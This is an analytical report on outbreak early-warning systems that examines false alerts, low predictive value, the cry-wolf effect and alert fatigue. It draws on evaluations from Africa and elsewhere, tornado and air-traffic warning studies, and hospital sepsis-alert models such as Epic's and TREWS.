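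The positive predictive value (PPV) of alerts in the Darfur pilot could not be calculated. *Evaluation of the early warning alert and response system mobile pilot* (Shimizu, Raja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the pilot's records from 31 August 2024 to 24 January 2025 remotely, because the area was too dangerous to visit. Several early alerts were false, especially for malaria and bloody diarrhoea, and some of these occurred only because clinics had seen more patients of every kind. The team adjusted the thresholds in response. Weak links to rapid response teams delayed verification, and only 27 percent of weekly reports arrived on time between September and November.

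Shimizu and colleagues also credit the pilot with helping to confirm that there was no suspected cholera or mpox between September and December. This is a rare recorded example of officials relying on the absence of alerts. It deserves some caution because only 5 of the 17 known health organisations in the two states were taking part as of December, and two of those had stopped reporting soon after they began.

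Across the border, WHO deployed the same software in camps for Sudanese refugees. Tewo, Thierno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the EWARS Mobile epidemiological surveillance tool*, count 1,645 alerts among children between August and December 2024. Staff reported 72 percent of alerts and carried out 88 percent of outbreak investigations on time, but at one site, Trejin, only 32 percent of investigations were on time. For acute flaccid paralysis, a possible sign of polio, the figure across the camps was 34 percent, far below the almost perfect record of the pilot in South Sudan.

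The Chadian study also reports a sensitivity of 81 percent, a specificity of 96 percent, a PPV of 72 percent and a negative predictive value (the share of non-alerts that are correct) of 50.2 percent. These four figures cannot all come from the same data. With that sensitivity and specificity, a PPV of 72 percent implies that outbreaks were present in about 11 percent of situations, which would make the negative predictive value about 97 percent. If 50.2 percent is correct, the PPV should be about 99 percent. The paper also lists 24 deaths from diphtheria among 11 cases. Its accuracy figures are best left out of any comparison.

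### What the records show about trust

Distrust is only one reason an alert may go unchecked, and the evaluations mostly cite practical obstacles. Lubogo and colleagues say few investigations took place in Somalia because of limited funding, and that trained staff kept leaving. Baertlein and colleagues attribute the delays in Doolo to security and resource problems. Teams in the two rural zones near Beni faced armed groups, long distances and bad roads.

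These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies tested whether distrust was a better one. Most of the evaluators worked for the ministries and organisations that ran the systems, and they didn't ask the staff who received alerts how many they expected to be true. The Vietnamese survey came closest, finding that 82 to 88 percent of respondents at each level agreed that event-based surveillance was very important for detecting public health events. But only about 30 percent of those invited replied, and people can think surveillance important while doubting most of the signals they receive.

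Incomplete records also make it harder to tell what happened to alerts. In Doolo, 64 of the 265 signals that MSF kept were still marked as pending. In Mambasa, alerts that nobody investigated may have dropped out of the data, which would make the 97 percent investigation rate too high. In one region of a Somali Red Crescent programme, staff had documented action on only 53 percent of the 115 alerts passed on for follow-up, according to *Community-based surveillance programme evaluation using the platform Nyss*.

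In Somalia, staff do not seem to have checked more alerts when past alerts had been more accurate. PPV rose after 2017 and then fell from 15.4 percent in 2019 to 9.7 percent in 2020, the year verification jumped to 34.5 percent. Verification may have increased because COVID-19 arrived and was added to the system that year, or because staff had fewer alerts to deal with. This evidence is weak because the 2017 PPV is based on three true alerts, the 2019 verification figure may be a copying error, and an officer in one district would not have known the national PPV.

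Beni provides better evidence, because the number of alerts grew as Ebola disappeared. The system received 6 alerts a day at the start and 922 a day at its peak in March 2020. Nearly two-thirds of the alerts came in the last six months, when hardly any could have been real. Teams still investigated almost all of them. Investigators also became more likely to validate patients who met the written definition, the opposite of what one would expect if they had stopped taking alerts seriously.

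This shows that staff can keep responding for two years to alerts that are almost always false, at least when they have dedicated teams and response funds and the disease is a deadly one that everyone has seen. It doesn't show that they trusted the alerts. Refresher training in November 2019 may explain some of the improvement. If the measure relied on symptoms that the investigators themselves recorded, a careless investigator who recorded few would have looked accurate.

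Pressure from managers can also keep alert numbers high. In Mambasa, the Ebola response had targets of 27.2 alerts per 10,000 people a week, with 20 to 60 percent of them validated. OKeeffe and colleagues write that managers frequently scolded surveillance staff at daily meetings for missing targets, and that teams may have influenced the data, knowingly or not, to meet them.

In these evaluations, the clearest evidence about trust concerns the people who send reports. In Doolo, focus groups said they expected something in return for every report. Herders had reported sick camels and received no help, because MSF could not treat animals, and they found the system less acceptable as a result. In Sierra Leone, Ratnayake and colleagues suspect that volunteers reported so few living patients because they feared their neighbours' reaction, particularly if the patient turned out not to have Ebola.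 If they are right, fear of raising a false alert kept some reports from ever reaching an officer.

### Low PPV as an accepted price

A low PPV is not necessarily a fault. Ratnayake and colleagues argue that it was to be expected in Sierra Leone, because community reporting trades accuracy for sensitivity and because few people had Ebola by then. They point out that when transmission is low, staff must investigate every alert and isolate and test every suspected patient to rule out Ebola, although most will be uninfected. On this view, a district officer who investigates an alert and finds no case has done the job properly.

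Some evidence for this comes from Kambia, a district where Ebola was still spreading. Over six weeks, officials confirmed Ebola in six patients with no known link to earlier cases, whom contact tracing would have missed. The volunteers found four of them one to three days after symptoms began, and the rest of the surveillance system found the other two after five and seven days. Negative results from tests on hundreds of reported bodies also helped show that the epidemic was over. Volunteers found three clusters of measles as well.

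Even so, the Sierra Leonean network detected only 16 of the 53 confirmed cases in its districts, and half of those 16 people were already dead. It was meant to supplement other surveillance, so 30 percent sensitivity was not a disaster, but it missed most cases despite producing thousands of false alerts. The argument for accepting false alerts is stronger in Beni, where the alert system found 804 cases and checks took little time, with teams arriving a median of 11 minutes after an alert.

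In Mambasa, admissions to the treatment centre doubled once every illness counted as an alert, and at times the centre had to send elsewhere up to half of the patients who needed isolation and testing. OKeeffe and colleagues believe that needless isolation probably damaged the community's trust and delayed care. They recommend widening an alert definition only if there is enough capacity to investigate, test and isolate the extra patients.

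The argument for sensitive systems also depends on someone checking the alerts. Somalia's system left about two-thirds of its alerts unverified in 2020, its best year for verification. A true alert does little good if nobody verifies it, and false alerts still take up the time of whoever opens them.

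## How repeated false alerts change the decision to act

An alert that is probably false can still be worth checking if the check takes little effort and would prevent enough harm when the alert is real. Staff who respond less after many false alerts may therefore be making a mistake, or they may have correctly learned that the system's alerts are unreliable.

### When a doubtful alert is worth checking

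As a benchmark, an officer should investigate an alert when

p × L > C

p = the chance that the alert is real

L = the loss that acting on a real alert averts

C = the cost of investigating

If the officer knows only that the system has sent an alert, p is the system's PPV. L covers only the harm prevented by checking now instead of learning of the outbreak later in some other way. If the clinic would have phoned the district the next morning anyway, L is small even if the disease is dangerous.

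In the invented district where 2.6 percent of alerts are real, checking an alert is worthwhile if early action on a real outbreak saves more than about 38 times the cost of a visit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a visit costs $60 in wages and fuel, and that reaching a real outbreak a week earlier saves $10,000 in treatment. An average alert is then worth 0.026 × $10,000, or $260, more than four times the cost of the visit. Over a year, the district would spend $48,000 checking all 800 alerts and save $210,000 on the 21 real ones. If early action saved only $1,000, perhaps because the disease is mild, an alert would be worth $26, less than the cost of the visit, and staff would be right to leave it.

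If an inexpensive phone call before each visit rules out nine in ten false alerts and no real ones, the chance that a remaining alert is real rises from 2.6 to 21 percent. A visit is then worthwhile if, when the alert is real, it averts a loss of at least roughly five times its cost.

The officer's personal costs and benefits can lead her to a different decision. The $10,000 goes to patients and the health ministry, while she may have to pay for the trip. Suppose the day costs her $25 in fuel and lost income, and finding an outbreak would bring her thanks and satisfaction worth $200 to her. An alert is then worth $5.20 to her on average, less than the $25 cost, so she stays at home and the health system misses an average net gain of $200.

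A health worker's decision to act on an alert can change even if the alerts become no more accurate. For example, the ministry could pay for her trip, or a supervisor could reprimand her for missing the deadline. The reprimand would be just as bad for her whether the alert was real or false, so its effect on her decision doesn't depend on the alerts' positive predictive value (PPV).

### What a run of false alerts teaches

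Few officers know their system's PPV, so they have to judge it from the alerts they have checked. That is a poor guide when real alerts are rare. With a PPV of 2.6 percent, and assuming that alerts are independent (whether one is real has no bearing on the next), the chance that 50 in a row are all false is

(1 − 0.026)⁵⁰ = 0.27

So about 27 percent of staff would find nothing in their first 50 alerts.

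| Alerts checked | Share of staff who have not yet seen a real one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77% |
| 26 | 50% |
| 50 | 27% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 114 | 5% |

An officer who checks two alerts a week would need 57 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a real one, but about 37 percent of staff would see two or more real alerts in their first 50. So two colleagues could hold opposite opinions of the same system, each based on a year of experience.

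An officer who sees 50 false alerts in a row can even reasonably conclude that the system probably never works. Suppose the officer starts out thinking it equally likely that the system is useless and that 2.6 percent of its alerts are real. A useless system always produces such a run, and a working one does so 27 percent of the time. After the run, the chance that the system is useless is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.27), or 79 percent. The next alert then has about a 0.5 percent chance of being real, so checking it is worth roughly $55 at the prices above. Because the visit costs $60, the officer would sensibly stop checking, even though the system works and an average alert is worth $260.

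An officer whose third alert happens to be real will overrate the system for a while, but she will keep checking alerts and gradually correct her estimate. An officer who gives up after 26 false alerts gets no more evidence, so she may never find out that she was wrong. If all staff followed that rule, half would stop checking before they saw a real alert. The order in which real and false alerts arrive therefore matters even to someone who reasons carefully.

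Long runs of false alerts would probably be more common in real data, because alerts aren't independent. One outdated expected count can trigger several false alerts, and one outbreak can trigger several real ones. If alerts came in groups of three, each all real or all false, 50 alerts would amount to about 17 independent ones, and about 64 percent of staff would see no real alert among the 50.

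### Experiments with false alarms

In the cry-wolf effect, earlier false warnings make people respond less to later ones. The psychologist Breznitz studied it using the threat of an electric shock. In one experiment in *Cry Wolf* (1984), participants went through three warnings, A, B and C, before the shock was due, and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was key to the connection between fear and protective behaviour, so in the next experiment he used instructions to change how long people had to decide.

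If outbreak staff, like Breznitz's participants, decide whether to act when they get the first message, reminders may do little once an officer has dismissed an alert. The comparison is loose, though, because those participants expected to be hurt themselves, while an officer who ignores an alert mostly puts other people at risk.

*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) measured how closely people's response rates follow the accuracy of alarms. Bliss had 138 students work on other tasks while he presented alarms of low, medium or high urgency, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10 percent or so used an all-or-none strategy. The result appeared in a journal as *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying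 Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995).

Probability matching, or responding to alerts at the rate they prove true, wastes effort when the alerts look alike. Suppose a quarter of alerts are true and a person scores a point for each one they handle correctly. Ignoring every alert earns 75 points out of 100. Responding to a random quarter of them earns 62.5 on average, because most of the responses go to false alerts and most of the true ones get none. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe the same tendency in choices between uncertain rewards, where it also lowers the total. By this scoring, an officer who cannot tell one alert from another should check all of them or none.

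In the invented district, staff who matched probabilities would check 21 of the year's 800 alerts, chosen at random, and find a real one about every two years. But this extrapolates far beyond Bliss's results, because Bliss's least accurate alarms were true about ten times as often as the district's.

Real staff can also choose which alerts to check. In China's system for hand, foot and mouth disease, about a quarter of the alerts that staff picked for a field visit led to a confirmed outbreak. That is far more than a random choice would have found, so staff were probably picking the more plausible alerts, even though the share they picked was close to the share that were real, as in probability matching.

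Bliss also found that the urgency of an alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates, but only modestly. The benchmark gives the size of the loss as much weight as the chance that the alarm is true, so people who followed it would have responded strongly to urgency. Labelling an alarm urgent in a laboratory may not have convinced students that the stakes were high.

People may also respond more slowly to a warning they doubt. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the positive predictive value of a warning (the share of warnings that were true) and found that people responded more slowly when the warnings had often been false.

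People don't always stop responding to warnings after false ones. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, had students sort items in a simulated factory with the help of a warning light that varied in accuracy. The students only partly adjusted to its accuracy, and until the end of the experiment they kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

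### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when there is no alarm. In his analysis, a rational operator's compliance depends on how often alarms are true, and reliance depends on how often the absence of an alarm means there is no hazard. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance without affecting reliance, while missed hazards should reduce reliance without affecting compliance.

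Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the reading left its safe range, which happened in half of each student's 80 trials of 30 seconds. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the response was right. One group had no help. The other three heard a scripted voice alarm and knew in advance whether it would make mistakes and of which kind.

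| Group | Alarms and misses in 80 trials | Detection score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect alarm | 40 true alarms | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Alarm prone to misses | 8 true alarms, 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Alarm prone to false alarms | 40 true alarms, 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Students whose alarm system was prone to false alarms told failures from normal readings less accurately and more slowly than students with no alarm. Students whose system was prone to missing failures did about as well as those with no alarm.

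In the study by Dixon and colleagues, the cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay in responding to true alarms. Students whose system was prone to false alarms still agreed with 93 percent of its true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds to respond to them, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues conclude that the slower students were checking the gauge first. These checks were far from perfect, because the students also agreed with 35 percent of the false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance in this way. Students whose alarm was prone to misses responded to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds and agreed with all of them.

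Surprisingly, users of the false-alarm-prone system don't seem to have relied on its silence. It never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Before any alarm or failure, their average error in keeping the target in place was 243, compared with 98 for the group with a perfect alarm and 131 for the group with none. The miss-prone group, which had good reason to watch the gauge, averaged 182, and the difference between the two groups with faulty systems was not statistically significant.

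Dixon and colleagues suggest that the frequent interruptions may have disrupted the tracking task, or that obvious mistakes lowered trust in the whole system, even when it was silent. Students may also have glanced at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Other experiments have also found a reverse effect, in which misses slightly reduce compliance, so the separation that Meyer's analysis calls for does not describe people very well.

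The study was small, with eight students in each group and one later excluded. Its conclusion that false alarms do more harm than misses applies only to performance on the two tasks. After a missed failure, a student saw a red screen and perhaps received a smaller bonus, while a missed cholera outbreak can kill people. A surveillance manager could therefore accept all the results in the table and still prefer a system that sends too many alerts.

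### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US National Weather Service tornado warnings are false alarms. These warnings resemble outbreak alerts in some ways, since the danger is rare and serious and responding takes some effort. But members of the public protect themselves, whereas health workers mostly protect others.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that proved false). With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. Longer notice before a tornado reduced casualties by about as much, so they concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more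 false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to have fewer false alarms.

Casualty records don't show who took shelter, so a study based on them can only infer that people stopped responding. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of affected counties within a month of each of 17 tornadoes or warnings and asked what they had done. For every additional ten points in a county's false alarm ratio, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and their odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing were about 39 percent lower.

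Trainor and colleagues found that survey respondents did not seem to know how often their storm warnings were false. Most counties had a false-alarm ratio above 50 percent, but 65 percent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10. This perceived frequency did not predict whether they acted, although the actual ratio did. It is unclear how people could learn to ignore warnings because of false alarms they hadn't noticed, though they may form a habit without keeping count. Other differences between counties could also explain the result, because everyone in a county shared one ratio and the model did not include the strength of the storm. Only 11 percent of the households that Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part, and they advise caution about the result.

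*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had acted. People again underestimated the ratio. In the first two surveys, their average estimate was 39 percent, while the true average was about 87 percent.

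This is weaker evidence against the cry-wolf effect than it looks, because false alarm rates varied little among respondents. About 30 percent lived in counties where every warning had been false, and few lived where most warnings were accurate. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having acted, perhaps because they noticed false alarms more after going to the trouble of taking shelter.

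The survey helps explain why many people put up with false alarms. When a warning came to nothing, respondents reported much more relief and gratitude than they had felt during the warning, and no more anger. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, although 55 percent said they would also look for more information before acting. Some of these answers may reflect what people think they ought to say. The reason respondents chose most often for not acting on a past warning was that they did not believe the storm was a threat (33 percent), while 21 percent cited a previous experience and 11 percent thought the alert was inaccurate.

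An officer who finds no cholera may feel relieved, but she is a day behind with her other work. Responding to a tornado warning usually takes less than an hour, and the person's own life may be at risk.

Whether a false alert was justified may also affect how health workers respond to it. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a justified warning of something that didn't happen, while 35 percent described a warning that never had good grounds. An officer might be less annoyed by an outbreak alert about three real measles cases that turn out to be unconnected than by one caused by a typing error.

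### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers are more like surveillance officers than tornado-warning recipients are, because they receive alerts as part of their job. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close more often.

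Air traffic controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They could see the traffic for themselves, so they did not depend on the alert to warn them of danger, and they could check a doubtful alert by glancing at the screen. Compliance is easy to maintain under those conditions, whatever people think of the software.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a broader analysis of several types of alert, found that controllers did not respond to most of them. Many of the alerts were very brief, and a controller who has already dealt with a conflict has nothing left to do when the alert appears. A surveillance officer may likewise ignore an automated text because the clinic phoned about the same cases the day before.

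### From these warnings to outbreak alerts

In the laboratory, students with the false-alarm-prone system heard 72 alarms in 40 minutes and learned after each one whether they had been right. An officer who received one alert a week would need nearly 17 months to hear as many, and would still not know whether some of them were true. The students could learn the error rate fairly well, but officers are probably more like the tornado respondents, who had little feedback and badly misjudged the rate. If so, officers' willingness to act may depend more on a few memorable trips than on the system's PPV, and they might not notice a moderate improvement in PPV.

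Outbreak alerts are also false far more often than the warnings in these studies, none of which had a PPV as low as the Chinese system's roughly 2 percent. The experiments suggest that people respond less often as PPV falls, but they are not a good basis for predicting the response rate at 2 percent. That rate need not be close to 2 percent, since the Beni teams investigated almost every alert.

The delay that Dixon and colleagues found in students seems likely to occur in officers too. Like the students, an officer who doubts an alert can check the underlying information first, in this case by phoning the clinic or asking for its patient register. Checking added little more than a second for students, but it might add a day or two for an officer if the clinic doesn't answer, and an outbreak can spread in that time. If the call settles the question, though, checking first is the better use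 of effort, as the benchmark shows.

The students and controllers in the experiments both received the alerts and investigated them, but in many surveillance systems different people do these two jobs. A hotline operator who passes every call to a district team loses nothing when a call proves false and may never hear the result, so the operator has little reason to develop a cry-wolf effect. The team has to do the work of checking false alerts, but may have orders to check them all. Judging from the experiments, the effect should be strongest where one person does the checking, sees the result and is free to decide whether to check the next alert, as at a Vietnamese commune health station that sorts residents' reports before telling the district. The evaluations of outbreak systems did not test this prediction.

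It is also unclear how far one real outbreak would repair the damage done by many false alerts. Trainor and colleagues asked how a correct warning between false ones changes people's perceptions, and how long the effect of a false alarm lasts, but their survey could not answer either question. They suspected that respondents rated false alarms as rare partly because a serious storm had just passed through. Similarly, an officer might tolerate more false alerts from a system that had detected a cholera outbreak in her own district, while a colleague in the next district who had received only false alerts would not have that reason to tolerate them.

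## Alert volume, workload and the cost of acting

An officer may leave an alert unchecked because she thinks it is false, or she may believe it but have a dozen others waiting or no fuel for the motorbike. The cry-wolf experiments mainly studied doubt, because the students could check an alarm with little more than a glance. In a real surveillance system all three reasons can apply at once, and the response rate does not show which one matters most.

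Suppose three hypothetical officers each receive 15 alerts a week and check five. Officer A thinks the other ten look false, Officer B runs out of time after five, and Officer C has fuel for only five trips. Their records look identical, but they would respond differently to more accurate alerts, more time or more fuel.

| Change | A, who doubts the alerts | B, who lacks time | C, who lacks fuel |
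|---|---|---|---|
| The system sends half as many alerts, just as often false | Checks 2 or 3 | Still checks 5 | Still checks 5 |
| More of the alerts look convincing | Checks more | Still checks 5 | Still checks 5 |
| A colleague takes over other duties | Still checks 5 | Checks more | Still checks 5 |
| The ministry pays for more fuel | Still checks 5 | Still checks 5 | Checks more |

If the system sent half as many alerts, the response rates of B and C would double from 33 to 67 percent with no extra visits, so a manager who looked only at the rate would think the change had worked.

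Officer A has lost trust in the alerts, while Officer B has alert fatigue, which too many alerts can cause even if every one of them is true. People often confuse the two because a system with a low PPV usually sends a lot of alerts, but a person can have one without the other. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said that staff did not rely on the alerts in their record system and so felt no fatigue from them. Reading every alert is tiring, and someone who has given up on a system can ignore them. The same participant dismissed a prompt about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they opened the record for a different purpose. The prompt may well have been accurate, and the participant might have acted on it if it had appeared an hour later.

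Hospital software logs both the alerts and the responses, so most measurements of alert volume come from there.

### Reminders in New York clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York clinics between 2010 and mid-2013. Software that applied rules to patients' records showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

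The researchers tested two explanations of alert fatigue. In the first, clinicians have too much information and too little time to sort it. In the second, people get used to an alert and stop noticing it.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. That is weak evidence against an effect of workload, because a part-time doctor with few patients a year can be as rushed at each visit as a full-time one.

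The 30 percent figure may reflect a fixed limit on how many extra tasks clinicians could do, as with Officer B, rather than less willingness to act. Clinicians received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit. If one more arrived, a clinician who always acted on the same number per visit would accept a 24 percent smaller share, which is well within the study's margin of error.

The finding about repeats may reflect doubt more than fatigue. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88 percent of its repeats, compared with 52 percent for those who had accepted it. A doctor who had a good reason to reject a reminder in March probably still has it in June. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand, so their study cannot distinguish doubt from fatigue.

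Clinicians showed little sign of getting used to alerts. Only one of the six new reminders that the researchers followed over time showed an early peak and then a decline. It was for influenza vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and in an earlier trial that the paper cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

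Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, nearly twice as many for each extra warning. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many medicines, was responsible. Unmeasured differences between patients could also have distorted the 30 percent figure.

### Messages from a health department

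The closest study to outbreak alerts is *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2013), which took place in King County, Washington, in 2010 and early 2011. Every three months, the researchers sent doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health workers a message about a real public health event by email, fax or text. Interviewers phoned the recipients five to ten days later and asked what the message had been about. The researchers also counted the messages that the county health department had sent to its own mailing lists around the same time.

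For each extra health department message a week, the odds of recalling the study's message fell by 41 percent. That would reduce a 60 percent chance of remembering it to about 47 percent. The volume was low by hospital standards, since even people on the mailing lists received only about one message a week in the busiest period. Some clinicians claimed to remember anything they were asked about, so interviewers also mentioned an invented topic. Of those who recognised the real topic after prompting, 28 percent said they remembered the invented one too, and the researchers did not count those answers as correct.

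Because these messages were true, repeated false alarms are unlikely to explain the result, which makes the study better evidence of fatigue than most. But it measured memory, and a clinician can forget a message after acting on it. The researchers also did not assign the number of messages at random. About a quarter of participants had subscribed to a mailing list, and they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected what they remembered.

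### Sepsis alerts that staff could and could not use

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Like an outbreak, it is uncommon, urgent and hard to recognise early. Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software. The first version, a statistical model fitted to past patients, calculated a risk score every 15 minutes.

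*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in 12 percent of the flagged stays, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

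Many of the correct alerts were also of little use because doctors had already begun treatment. Only about one in 38 of the patients the model flagged, 183 in total, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. An alert about a patient already on the right drug prevents almost no harm, so its benefit hardly justifies the time it takes to open.

The paper concludes that the model created a large burden of alert fatigue, but this is an inference, because its main results cover the number and accuracy of alerts and not how staff responded. Epic measured accuracy differently. It had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition he considered imprecise.

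Those results are for the original version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, a machine-learning model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, with thresholds set so that each version caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. PPV was 13 to 26 percent for the new version and 7 to 14 percent for the old one.

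That is an improvement, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The researchers also simulated a rule that silenced further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. It greatly reduced the number of alerts but PPV stayed low, so the rule would help Officer B but do little for Officer A.

Staff engaged much more with another machine-learning system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals and detected 82 percent of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts, 53 percent of them within an hour. The paper gives response rates of 6 to 45 percent for most comparable systems.

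Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38 percent of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. Like the Ebola teams in Beni, they kept responding although most alerts were false, and in both cases the check was quick. The TREWS patients were already in the building, and clinicians entered their evaluations on the system's own page. TREWS also sent fewer alerts, about one for every 15 patient visits it screened, while the Epic model flagged nearly one in five stays at Michigan, though the two groups of patients may not be comparable.

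Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. Most could not explain how the model differed from the rule-based alert it had replaced, and this did not bother them. They disliked the old alert because it kept firing for patients they had already ruled out. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers had changed TREWS to send an alert only after a sign of organ damage, which shortened the warning time but gave staff something to verify. Designers of outbreak systems face a similar choice, since an officer can verify three patients with a rash much more easily than a forecast of measles next month.

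Mirugwe (2026) argues in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that TREWS did better than the Epic model largely because clinicians helped design it. That may be right, but Mirugwe acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support. The evidence for TREWS also comes partly from its developers, who co-wrote the interview study.

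Physician's Weekly summarises a 2022 study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues, covering 6,877 patients whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. But a ward with enough staff to confirm alerts quickly probably also treats patients quickly, so staffing could explain part of the difference. Randomised evidence is less common. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found only three that measured effects on care or patients in practice. One was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60 percent under usual care.

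### Wearable monitors

Nurses on general wards usually check vital signs every four to six hours, and each check takes about five minutes. Wearable sensors measure pulse, breathing and oxygen continuously, which could save that time and catch deterioration sooner, but they also produce alarms. Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, reviewed 67 studies of these devices. Of the 48 that dealt with alerting, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 mainly positive effects and 4 mixed effects. In some hospitals, staff ignored the alarms or turned them off.

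The review did not assess the quality of the studies, so a tiny pilot counts as much as a large trial. The 30 negative studies show that problems with alarms are common, but not how much those problems harmed patients. The sensors also created work unrelated to the number or accuracy of alarms, such as recording the same readings twice. Nurses might therefore turn off an alarm because they doubt it, are overloaded or are trying to finish the paperwork.

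### Clinics and coordinators in Kenya

In 2013 and 2014, Kenya's health ministry tested mSOS, a text-message system that used no AI, in a randomised trial. Clinic staff sent a coded text about any patient with a suspected notifiable disease, such as cholera, measles or neonatal tetanus, and it went to national, county and sub-county officials at once. Clinics with mSOS reported 25 of 130 notifiable cases (19 percent) and clinics without it reported 1 of 39 (3 percent), so about four-fifths of cases went unreported even with the system.

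For *Understanding mSOS* (2017), Toda, Njeru and colleagues interviewed 32 heads of clinics, most of them nurses, and 11 of the sub-county coordinators who had to respond first. The table shows how many in each group raised each main problem. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Problem | Clinic heads (of 32) | Coordinators (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Power cuts and network failures | 17 | 9 |
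| Transport and funds for visits | – | 10 |
| Missing forms and poor grasp of case definitions | 10 | 6 |
| Workload and too few staff | 6 | 6 |
| No better feedback or supervision after training | 10 | – |
| Paying for phone credit | – | 4 |
| Managers who did not take surveillance seriously | – | 3 |

Almost everyone liked mSOS, and all 11 coordinators and 30 of the clinic heads wanted the ministry to extend it. Coordinators had difficulty responding to the messages, however. They had motorbikes but struggled to get fuel, and some paid for maintenance themselves. Floods made some roads impassable. Clinics could text for free, but coordinators used their own phone credit to open the web portal where they were supposed to record their response.

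Staffing also limited reporting. In a clinic with one nurse, nobody reported while she was away, and if she was transferred, her replacement might not know how to use the system. Colleagues were sometimes reluctant to take charge of the phone.

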